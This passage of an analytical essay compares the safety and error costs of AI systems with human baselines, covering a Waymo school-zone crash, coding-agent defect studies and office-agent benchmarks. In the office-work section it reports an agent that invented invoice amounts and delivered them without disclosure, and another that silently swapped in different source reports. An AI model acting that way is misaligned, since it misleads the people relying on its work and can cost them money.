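By this estimate, the Waymo would have avoided the collision if it had been going 2 mph slower. An attentive person driving at a little under 12 mph would have avoided it too, despite reacting later. The girl had nearly crossed in front of the Waymo when it hit her, so a slower car might have missed her even without stopping. This strongly supports Koopman's view. Driving 300 feet at 12 mph instead of 17 takes only five seconds longer.

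The best reply to him is in the top two rows. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and the Waymo was already driving well below it. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, similarly said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones and many people don't. An attentive person driving at the limit would have hit the girl at almost full speed. Waymo gave its model driver the same approach speed as the Waymo, so it may have been generous to human drivers.

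Which effect matters more depends on how fast people drive past that school in the morning, and neither Waymo nor Koopman gives a figure. But their claims could both be true, since the Waymo may have done less damage than a typical driver would have and still driven less carefully than a good driver would. Waymo can't consistently dismiss the second point, because it takes credit for early caution elsewhere. In its earlier simulations of fatal crashes, it reported that its software prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without an urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down to let another vehicle turn.

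#### The problem of hindsight

A standard based on what a careful driver would have done can become impossible to meet, because after any crash someone can argue that the car should have been going slower. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article broadly sympathetic to Koopman, acknowledges this problem. Two experienced bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong, but engineers have to decide in advance what the software should do. The article still calls the objection weak in this case, because the signs of danger were obvious before the girl appeared. It proposes fixed requirements for places such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car detected and how it responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault.

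The article puts more weight on the harm caused by delay. If regulators keep driverless cars off the road until they match a professional driver, ordinary people will drive those miles instead. Waymo's figures through June 2026 suggest how many extra injury crashes this could cause. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 3.1 fewer than human drivers. Even if a delay led to cars that never injured anyone, those cars would have to drive nearly five miles for each mile people drove during the delay to make up for the extra crashes. This is a good argument against a long ban, but a poor one against making the cars slow down near schools, which a company could presumably do without taking them off the road.

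#### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January 2026 into a question close to Koopman's. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time and place, and whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits in and around school zones. The speed limits could matter here because the car left a 15-mph zone about 40 feet, and roughly two seconds, before the impact. NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside that zone.

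The NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the collision by September 2026. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reported no result.

NHTSA also asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had driven through a school zone. With that number, researchers could start to compare Waymo's rate of school-zone collisions with the human rate. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answer blank.

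The November article was mainly about another problem near schools, Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 to fix this, and NHTSA was now investigating whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it was in place. Koopman suggests that the cars may be 10 times worse than human drivers at handling school buses, though he doesn't show the calculation. Even if he's right, the overall crash rate might barely change, because school buses are a tiny part of city driving. So a car can be much safer than the average driver over all its miles and still be worse than most drivers in one situation.

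### What each human baseline measures

The previous section gave estimates of about 180 injury crashes for Waymo's cars over 271 million miles and 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance, a net figure of −840. Comparing the cars with a better human driver reduces the 1,020 and moves the net figure towards zero. The table gives rough estimates where there is some evidence for them.

| Compared with | Question | Net injury crashes |
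|---|---|---|
| All drivers | Are there fewer crashes than if the public had driven those miles? | −840 |
| An attentive driver | Does the software react well to sudden danger? | No road data |
| Drivers of newer cars | How much of the improvement comes from the software rather than from having a new car? | About −640 |
| Professional drivers | Is the robotaxi safer than a taxi driver? | No comparable rate |
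| A careful and competent driver | Did the car drive acceptably? | No measured rate |
| A person with driver assistance | Would the technology prevent more crashes by helping people drive? | About −330 |

**All drivers** are the right baseline for a policy that would replace driving of every kind, because driverless cars would then replace drunk drivers too and prevent their crashes. They are a less suitable baseline for a robotaxi that mostly replaces sober taxi drivers. About 30% of US road deaths in 2023 were in crashes that involved a drunk driver, by NHTSA's count. If removing drunk drivers cut injury crashes by the same share, which is probably an overestimate, the human figure would fall to about 710 and the net figure would be −530.

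Nobody can measure an always-attentive driver's crash rate on real roads because no such driver exists. The simulations give a rough idea of how Waymo's reactions compare, but they start from fatal crashes and can't be converted into injuries per mile.

**Drivers of newer cars.** In the Swiss Re study of insurance claims, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. For every 100 claims by all drivers, Waymo would therefore have 8 and drivers of newer cars about 80 over the same distance. The 80 is imprecise because the percentages are rounded, and people who buy newer cars may also drive differently.

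**Professional drivers.** A robotaxi company sells the same service as a taxi driver, so professional drivers are the natural comparison for a passenger choosing between the two. But the comparisons by Waymo and IIHS don't separate professional drivers from other drivers. Professionals would need 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver to match Waymo. That seems unlikely, especially in busy city traffic, but this is a guess.

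**A careful and competent driver.** The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would be otherwise. The road safety aim concerns the overall effect of automated vehicles, compared with the driving that would have happened anyway. The driver standard is stricter because many drivers are neither careful nor competent, so a fleet could make the roads safer and still fall short of it.

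The phrase resembles the test British law already applies to people, who are driving carelessly if they fall below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts can apply that test to one incident at a time, but it doesn't specify a crash rate. UN rules on automated lane-keeping have turned a similar phrase into computer models that classify crashes as preventable or not. Those rules were written for roads without pedestrians, so they are little help in deciding whether a driver should have avoided hitting a child outside a school.

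**A person with driver assistance.** Comparing a driverless car with an unaided person credits the machine with any improvement that the same sensors and braking software could also give a human driver. Axios reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and concluded that Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software justified a 50% discount. For such assistance, the table uses a 50% reduction in injury crashes. This assumption is weak because an insurer's discount is partly a marketing decision and Tesla's data may not be representative of city streets. If it is correct, driver assistance would achieve well over half of Waymo's reduction with a person still at the wheel.

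These adjustments can also be combined. If sober drivers have 30% fewer injury crashes, newer cars cut the rest by 20% and driver assistance halves what remains, the human total falls to about 290, which is still above Waymo's 180. The true human total would probably be higher than 290, because the three adjustments partly remove the same crashes. The choice of baseline therefore greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage, but only a much safer human driver than any of these would eliminate it.

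None of the baselines quite matches the definition of net accident cost, which depends on the work the machine displaced. A robotaxi passenger might otherwise have called an Uber, driven home drunk, taken a bus or stayed in. Streetsblog cites a finding that drivers are killed at 10 times the rate of public-transport riders, so a robotaxi that replaces a bus trip should be compared with a far safer alternative than one that replaces a drunk driver. An accurate net figure would require surveying passengers about how they would otherwise have travelled.

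### Choosing a baseline for office work

The invoice company has the same choice. The table compares its agent's gross accident cost of $1.2 million with the cost of errors by four kinds of clerk. The human error rates after the first row are invented to show how the result changes.

| Compared with | Human error rate | Human accident cost | Agent's net accident cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks it replaced | 1% | $2.0 million | −$0.8 million |
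| The average clerk in the industry | 0.8% | $1.6 million | −$0.4 million |
| An expert clerk | 0.3% | $0.6 million | +$0.6 million |
| A clerk using AI | 0.4% | $0.8 million | +$0.4 million |

The first row shows how the company's own accident costs changed. A regulator can't use it to judge whether agents improve invoicing in general, because this company's clerks may have been unusually careless. The industry average is better for that, provided the agents and the people handle similar invoices. If companies give agents the simple invoices and people the disputed ones, the comparison will make the agents look better than they are.

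An expert is a useful standard for unusually large payments, because the company could afford to have its best clerk check each one. Using that standard for all million payments is misleading, since the company could never have hired enough experts to process them. A critic who compares every agent with the best person in the profession subtracts an expert's errors from the agent's, when the errors to subtract are those of the people who would otherwise have done the work.

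Koopman's objection also applies to office work. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder, as one reportedly did to the Swedish television show, and its developer shows that the agent noticed the mistake and stopped faster than a person would have. That comparison starts too late if a careful administrator would have made a backup before deleting anything. A fair test has to start when the person or agent receives the task, so that it includes the precautions each takes.

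The clerk using AI is the most relevant baseline for a company that hasn't yet decided whether to automate. In the example, keeping the clerks and giving them AI would cut accident costs by $0.4 million compared with the agent working alone. That saves 40 cents an invoice, which pays for 36 seconds of a clerk's time at $40 an hour. If the clerks averaged longer than that on each invoice, their wages would exceed the savings.

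## Do coding agents introduce more defects than programmers?

The best studies published in 2026 disagree. Merged code from AI agents either needs fixing about 1.6 times as often as programmers' code or causes bugs about equally often, depending on how researchers count defects. Most of the evidence concerns agents from 2025 and early 2026, and none of it shows how much a defect costs.

Software is still a better test than the invoice example, because researchers can measure the error rates instead of inventing them. Agents and programmers both submit pull requests, many of them on GitHub, a code-hosting site where public projects record every change and what happened to the code afterwards. This section covers defects in the code itself, not the outages and deleted databases that agents cause by acting on live systems.

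### Four ways to count defects

Early research mostly tested whether code was correct when a model first generated it, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Newer studies track AI-generated code in real projects, each using one of four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found in review | Problems that a person or a tool flags in a proposed change | Bugs that reviewers overlook, and whether a flagged problem would ever have done harm |
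| Later fixes | Merged changes that someone soon has to correct | Bugs nobody has noticed, slow fixes and fixes made in other files |
| Traced origins | Changes that last touched the lines a later bug fix altered | Bugs caused by missing code. It also blames many innocent changes |
| Production incidents | Failures in software that people are using | Bugs that cause no visible failure, and often which change caused the failure |

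These measures exclude mistakes that the programmer or agent corrects before saving the change to the project's history. *Between the Commits* (2026) looked for such mistakes in the session records of a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 instances of writing code, the agent made an error and later corrected it. Four of these errors were in the program itself, and the other 11 were in its tests. Programmers also constantly make and correct such mistakes, but the paper identifies no comparable figure for them.

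### Two studies that disagree

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted later fixes to merged pull requests. For each pull request, they looked for another that was merged into the same project within 30 days, was labelled a bug fix and edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether the second change repaired a mistake in the first. Only about a tenth of the candidate fixes for agents' code passed this check. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample, 27 of the 30 fixes that the model had accepted were genuine, both for agents' code and for people's.

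Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The interval is wide because only 74 agent changes and 95 human ones needed fixing.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix", "crash" or "broken", then used a standard algorithm called SZZ to find which earlier change had last touched the repaired lines. Agents' pull requests were flagged this way as the source of a bug slightly less often than people's in each of the four periods studied. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and was negligible in size even then.

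| | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Verified fix within 30 days | Origin of a later bug fix |
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 by agents, 4,063 by people | 2,275 by agents, 2,275 by people |
| Projects | Popular projects in any language | Fairly popular Python projects |
| Data collected up to | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| Agents | Mostly Devin and Codex | Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin |
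| Result for agents | 1.62 times the human odds | No added risk |

### Why the results can differ

Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it is error-prone. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a version of the SZZ algorithm that had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier test by other researchers. In other words, 61% of the changes it flagged had not introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. If it wrongly flags changes by agents and people at the same rate, the two groups will look more alike than they are. For example, if agents really cause 60% more bugs and 39% of the flagged human changes did introduce a bug, SZZ would show an excess of only about 23% (0.39 × 1.6 + 0.61 ≈ 1.23). This error can shrink a difference but can't reverse it, so if agents do cause more bugs, chance or something else would have to explain why they did slightly better in the study.

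**The choice of tasks.** *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) analysed the collection of pull requests from which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues drew their sample. New features made up 43% of agents' pull requests and 28% of people's, while people did more routine maintenance. A new feature presumably has more ways to go wrong than an updated build script, so agents' code could need more fixes overall even if agents were as careful as people at each kind of task. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same project, but not on the same kind of task. The size of the changes is a less likely explanation, since the typical pull request changed about 90 lines in both groups.

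In the Python projects, agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies and tests, where serious bugs are less likely. So the mix of tasks may have made agents look worse in one study and better in the other.

Agents' code tends to change sooner than people's. Pham and Ghaleb found that functions and classes that were later removed had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent added them and 34 days if a person did. A 30-day observation window would therefore miss more than half of the removals of people's code. If bug fixes follow the same pattern, counting only those made within 30 days exaggerates the agents' share. The effect is probably modest, though, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about half of the fixes in their 30-day window came in the first week for both groups.

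The other study has no fixed time limit for finding bugs, so people had about a year to find bugs in its oldest changes but only days for its newest. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that agents' bug rate fell between the second and third periods, and suggest that the agents or their reviewers had improved. Part of the fall could have occurred because nobody had yet found all the bugs in the newer changes.

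Developers who use agents may submit more changes of every kind, including fixes, which could explain a higher raw count of later fixes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) analysed company data and found that developers who submitted an AI-labelled pull request were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. It found no significant excess of fixing. This objection is weaker for verified fixes. The odds of a candidate fix were 1.41 times as high for agents as for humans, and this ratio rose to 1.62 once the language model had discarded unrelated fixes.

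**Review.** Missing reviews don't seem to explain why agents' code might need more fixes than people's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that in projects with pull requests from both, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. I calculate from their counts that a person helped review about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. Those reviews may have differed in quality, since a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool. The paper also gives a higher overall figure of 61% for agents' pull requests without a recorded review, but that includes projects where people's pull requests might not have been reviewed either.

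Review also affects which code is compared. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, maintainers merged 77% of agents' pull requests and 83% of people's. If maintainers rejected the agents' worst work, the defect rate of merged code depends on the reviewers as well as the agents, and the reviewers' time should be counted in the supervision term.

The study of verified fixes is the better measurement because the fixes it counts were confirmed to be real. But its figure of 1.62 mostly reflects Devin and a newly released Codex. To leave 30 days for fixes, the study could include only changes merged by the end of May 2025, the month Codex came out. The shared period contained only four usable merges from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot, so almost all of the agents' verified fixes must have come from Codex and Devin.

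### Evidence from reverts and security checks

A revert, which undoes a change completely, is a cruder sign of failure than a fix. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched 180 million repositories (folders that hold a project's code and history). Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (saved changes). This was 32% below the human rate, which was therefore about 1.6%.

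The second result looks even better for agents. When a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the commit just before the fix only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. The same ratio was 0.38 for the agent OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

But this measure counts only bugs that people fixed, and agents often fix their own. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people submitted 27% of the verified fixes for agents' code, compared with 89% for people's code. If those percentages applied here, the measure would miss most of the agents' bugs and few of the human ones. Correcting for that would multiply the three ratios by about 3.3, to roughly 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8. This correction is very rough because the percentages come from different agents and projects, but it is large enough to remove the agents' apparent advantage.

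Results for commercial code are also mixed. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) followed changes over 12 months and found that AI-written code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but was reverted less often once in production. Automated checks and reviewers seem to have caught much of the bad code, which again moves some of the cost from accidents to prevention.

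Agents may do worse than programmers on security. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses and vulnerable dependencies at the time of merging. Neither fixes nor reverts would show this quickly, because a weakness can sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it.

Which agent wrote the code also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that, on several measures, they differed more from each other than from people. An average for "AI code" can therefore change just because developers switch agents.

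### How much of the "human" code did people write?

All these comparisons need a set of changes that people wrote. Researchers usually assume that a person wrote any change not marked as an agent's, but that assumption is becoming less reliable.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. All of them changed infrastructure code, which automatically sets up servers, networks and access permissions. They called an agent "disclosed" if it opened the pull request itself or if the pull request carried an agent's signature. They searched every commit in the remaining pull requests for smaller traces, such as a footer reading "Generated with Claude Code", and called the agent "silent" if they found any.

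| Author | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| People (no agent trace found) | 57.1% |
| Conventional bots | 31.8% |
| Silent agents | 8.0% |
| Disclosed agents | 3.1% |

A researcher who looked only for disclosed agents would have missed nearly three quarters of the agents' pull requests and counted them as human work. Excluding conventional bots, which mostly update software versions, 12.3% of the supposedly human pull requests contained traces of an agent. This is a minimum, since a programmer can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

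Hidden agents bias the human baseline towards the agents' own rate:

Measured human rate = (1 − hidden share) × true human rate + hidden share × agent rate

The table shows how much this could matter if a study measured the same rates as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people) and hidden agents made mistakes as often as labelled ones.

| Hidden agents' share of "human" code | True human rate | Agent rate ÷ true human rate |
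|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.34% | 1.6 |
| 12.3% | 2.15% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.77% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.00% | 3.7 |

When some of the code counted as human-written comes from agents, the measured difference between agents and people is smaller than the real one, whichever group is better. A finding of "no difference" is therefore the hardest to interpret, because the two groups may perform equally or the contamination may have hidden a real difference.

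Hidden agents usually make the two groups look more alike, but they were probably rare in the study that found the 1.62 ratio. Barrak and colleagues found fewer than 100 agent pull requests a month before May 2025, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found very few signs of agents in their human sample. Conventional bots may have been a bigger problem, and they can make agents look worse. Duma and colleagues inspected the collection the human sample came from and removed 1,044 of its 6,618 "human" pull requests, about 16%, because bots or agents had created them. If bots created 16% of the human sample and their changes never needed fixing, the true human rate would be 2.78%, and the agents' rate would be 1.3 times as high rather than 1.62 times.

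Later studies will have more trouble with hidden agents. By May 2026, these agents were opening nearly a fifth of all infrastructure pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, also a minimum, in repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Experiments that assign some programmers to work without AI would avoid the problem, but volunteers are hard to find. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now considers controlled measurement nearly impossible because the keenest users refuse to work without the tools.

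#### Defects in infrastructure code

Barrak and colleagues also compared code quality, after moving the silent agents they had identified out of the human group. They matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same project and about the same time, and checked both for six "sustainability smells", signs of wasteful or awkward configuration. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3% (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25).

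This is good evidence that agents and people were similarly likely to choose such configurations, but it is limited evidence about accidents. The study did not measure how often a change caused an outage or exposed private data. The most common smell was keeping a record of the infrastructure on a local disk instead of in shared storage. Others included oversized servers and very long log retention. In a quarter of the confirmed cases, the code or project documents included a reason for the choice.

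The disclosed agents were also unrepresentative. They accounted for only 351 of the 2,645 pairs and introduced code smells in 15.1% of their pull requests, compared with 13.1% for the people they were matched with. For undisclosed agents, the rate was 9.6%, compared with 9.8% for their human matches. The difference for disclosed agents could easily be chance, but a study restricted to them would have left out most of the agents' work.

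### The vendors' figures

Companies that sell tools for managing AI-written code have published some of the most widely quoted numbers. *Our new report* (2025), by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-assisted pull requests and 6.45 in human ones, a ratio of about 1.7. CodeRabbit examined 320 pull requests it classed as AI-assisted and 150 it classed as human, and acknowledges that it assumed a person had written any change without signs of AI.

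An issue here is a comment on the code, not necessarily a bug. Formatting and naming problems counted, and the biggest difference was in readability, where AI had more than three times as many issues. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article sponsored by CodeRabbit, gives 194 logic and correctness errors per 100 AI pull requests, 75% more than for people, which implies about 111 for people. The difference of 0.83 errors per pull request is only about a fifth of the total gap of 4.38 issues. A 75% excess of logic errors would still matter if the count is right, but reviewers may have caught many of them before the proposed changes were merged.

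The choice of rules can even reverse the result. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran an automated checker over Python samples and flagged 55% of those written by people and 39% of those from an OpenAI model. The human samples had 2.3 times as many defects in total. But 47% of the human defects were violations of one rule, which forbids using parts of a program that its author meant to keep internal. Leaving those out of the human count reduces the ratio to about 1.2. Programmers often break that rule on purpose, so it makes little sense to count every violation as a bug.

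Asking a language model to judge the code doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used one to assess whether pull requests came with evidence of testing, and agents did better than people across 1,454 matched pairs. However, the model agreed with human reviewers' labels at most 60% of the time, below the 80% required in advance, and the human reviewers barely agreed with each other.

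#### The Cortex calculation

Cortex's *Engineering in the Age of AI* uses production incidents, which are closer to real damage. Cortex, which sells software for managing engineering teams, reports that pull requests per author rose by 20% between the third quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025, while incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%. Multiplying the two gives the change in incidents per author:

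1.20 × 1.235 ≈ 1.48

That is about 48% more incidents per author. The extra pull requests alone would have produced a 20% increase. CodeRabbit quotes the same two increases in its announcement and attributes the rise in pull requests to AI.

The calculation doesn't show that AI caused the extra incidents. Cortex compared two periods without a control group of similar companies that hadn't adopted AI, and it didn't separate incidents caused by AI-written code from the rest. Between the two periods, the companies may have cut staff, built more complicated systems or started recording incidents they used to ignore. Cortex doesn't say how many companies the figures cover, only that there were several.

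Even the 48% may be slightly wrong, because multiplying averages doesn't always give the average of the products. Suppose pull requests per author rise by 40% at one company and incidents per pull request rise by 47% at another, while the other measure stays the same at each. The average increases are 20% and 23.5%, the same as Cortex's, but incidents per author rise by an average of 43.5%, not 48%.

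Another vendor reports an increase ten times as large as Cortex's. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7% in two years of data on 22,000 developers. AI could have raised incidents at both vendors' customers, but a difference this large suggests that the figures depend heavily on which companies the vendors studied and what those companies record as an incident.

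### The missing human baselines

The human error rate for software depends heavily on how errors are defined, so no single number is enough. In the studies above, developers reverted about 1.6% of human commits, and 2.3% of human pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. Neither figure is a defect density, which is usually the number of bugs per thousand lines of code. Dividing the fix rate by the size of a typical pull request wouldn't give a reliable density, because a few very large changes can contain most of the lines.

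There is even less evidence on failed releases. Cortex reports that the change failure rate, which it defines as the share of deployments that a company rolls back, rose by 30%. It doesn't give the rate itself, so the increase could have been from 2% to 2.6% or from 20% to 26%. The definition also leaves out failures that engineers fixed with a quick patch instead of a rollback. To get its own human baseline, a company would need records from before its programmers started using AI, and would have to adjust them for any later change in the kind of work.

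There also seems to be no comparison yet of programmers with agents released in late 2026. The most recent pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' data date from May 2026, and they used a model version from September 2026 to classify code that older agents had written. Some delay is unavoidable because bugs take time to appear. Current agents may be much better than the ones in these studies, but people may also give them harder work, so their defect rate may not have fallen.

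### What a cost per defect would require

A defect matters mainly because of the work of repairing it and the damage it does before then. The studies give some evidence of who does the repairs, but not of how long they take. At the rates Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, 1,000 merged agent changes lead to about 37 verified fixes, and 1,000 human changes to about 23. But if people submit 27% of the fixes for agents' code and 89% of those for human code, they submit about 10 fixes for the agents and 21 for the programmers. Agents' code could therefore need more fixes while programmers spend less time fixing it.

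As an invented example, suppose a fix costs $400 when a person submits it and $50 when an agent or bot does, including the time someone spends requesting and checking it.

| Per 1,000 merged changes | Agents' code | People's code |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fixes | 36.8 | 23.4 |
| Submitted by people, at $400 | 10.1 | 20.8 |
| Submitted by agents or bots, at $50 | 26.7 | 2.6 |
| Repair cost | about $5,400 | about $8,500 |

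The agents' repairs are about $3,100 cheaper, but their code has 13.4 more defects. The saving disappears if defects average more than about $230 of damage each before someone fixes them. If one defect in a thousand caused a $500,000 loss, those losses alone would average $500 per defect.

To replace the invented prices, companies would have to record how long each repair took and what the defect cost them and their customers. They would also need to trace each incident to the change that caused it and know whether a person or an agent wrote that change. These records would still omit undiscovered bugs and the cost of security weaknesses that attackers exploit years later. Some extra costs don't involve defects. In the C++ study, the computing resources used by AI-written code had grown about 5% more than those used by human-written code by early 2026.

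## Do agents make costlier mistakes than people in office and database work?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the average mistake in office or database work costs more when an agent makes it. Tests that compare agents with people mostly measure how often the work was good enough, and the few that grade the harm of a failure are mainly about medicine. News reports of agents deleting databases show how much one mistake can cost, but people have deleted databases too, and the loss has depended mostly on whether a usable backup survived.

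### Tests on the same office tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford gave the same 16 tasks to freelancers and AI agents. The tasks included checking attendance records, designing a logo and copying figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and ran every task on four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4.

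The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

The most worrying failures involved invented or substituted data. One agent couldn't read the scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to extract numbers from company reports a user had supplied, and switched to reports it found online. A clerk who can't read a bill will usually leave the cell blank or ask someone. A blank cell takes a few minutes to fill in, but if the amount is invented, the company may pay it.

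Whether an agent saves money also depends on whether anyone notices its failures. OpenHands with Claude saved about $22 per task. If the gap in success rates is in percentage points, agents failed on roughly 32 to 50 more tasks in every 100 than people did, so the saving disappears once each extra failure costs more than about $45 to $69. A customer who spots a failure immediately can hire a freelancer for $25 and still save money, but one who unknowingly pays a made-up bill may lose more than the agent saved.

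These results describe models from 2025, and newer comparisons are less favourable to people. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared three human annotators with an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 questions about a collection of documents. The people were generally slower and less accurate. In searches of the full collection, agents given text already extracted from the PDFs were about nine times as fast as the people, with 64% higher relative accuracy. Agents working from the PDFs were about twice as fast, but they sometimes failed to read a file or refused to answer, which the people never did.

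*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) found the opposite. Its 20 experts, who could use agents as assistants, outperformed agents working alone at every level of difficulty. Their expertise and access to agents make them a poor stand-in for the ordinary staff whom agents replace. The freelancers in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study weren't a purely human baseline either, because about a quarter of their work involved AI tools.

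### How harmful are the failures?

None of these comparisons measured what a failure would cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test based on real work from 44 occupations, came closer. Experts compared AI models' work with a professional's on 220 tasks, without being told which was which, and preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. Other experts then rated how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost.

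| Rating | Share of GPT-5's losing work | Share of all its work, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic if used | about 3% | 1.8% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% | 16% |
| Usable, but worse than the professional's | about 48% | 29% |
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% | 14% |

I calculated the last column by assuming that GPT-5 lost every comparison it didn't win, which overstates its losses because some were ties. "Catastrophic" covered work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a misdiagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

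OpenAI did not grade the professionals' losing work in the same way, so there is no human figure to subtract from the 1.8%. The professionals probably made only a few catastrophic mistakes, since they had an average of 14 years' experience.

OpenAI's cost estimates don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A professional's work on a task cost $361 on average. Having GPT-5 try first, with an expert paid $86 to review the result and redo the task if GPT-5's work was worse, cost about $307, a saving of $54. OpenAI assumed that the reviewer would catch every inferior result. If reviewers missed a tenth of the catastrophic ones, about 1 task in 550 would go out with a catastrophic mistake, and the saving would disappear if each of those mistakes cost more than about $30,000. That cost seems unlikely for a mistake in a marketing brochure but plausible for one in a diagnosis or a large contract.

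There seems to be no similar severity grading for newer models, but there is a newer count of harmful actions. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models on 690 simulated office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records. They counted unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person. GPT-4 Turbo took such actions in 22.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested in June 2026, did so in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks.

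This is good evidence that agents have become less accident-prone, though the tasks have been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them. It doesn't show how agents compare with people, because no office workers took the test. It also doesn't measure severity, since a needless half-hour meeting counts the same as a confidential email sent to a competitor.

The same kind of mistake can also vary widely in cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on scanned financial records. About three quarters of the failed attempts gave a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers differed from the correct one by a single digit. Agents most often confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9. If an agent reads an invoice for $81,240 as $61,240, the supplier is underpaid by $20,000, but if it misreads the cents, the error is less than a dollar. A clerk's misread digit would cost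 just as much, so the comparison depends on how often agents and clerks misread digits and whether anyone checks their work.

Some expensive errors are omissions. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, which sells AI training data, gives the example of a client who asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

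Excluding $250,000 of gain would save her at most $37,500 in tax at a 15% rate. She would lose that saving only if the sale slipped by at least seven months. If the chance of that were 5%, the expected cost of not mentioning the deadline would be under $1,900. Human tax advisers also forget to mention deadlines, and an agent that makes this mistake in one case out of a hundred could easily cost less than an adviser who makes it in two.

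### A comparison with doctors

The best comparison that weights errors by harm comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. The researchers then scored recommendations from AI systems and 101 US doctors, giving severe errors the most weight.

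The AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

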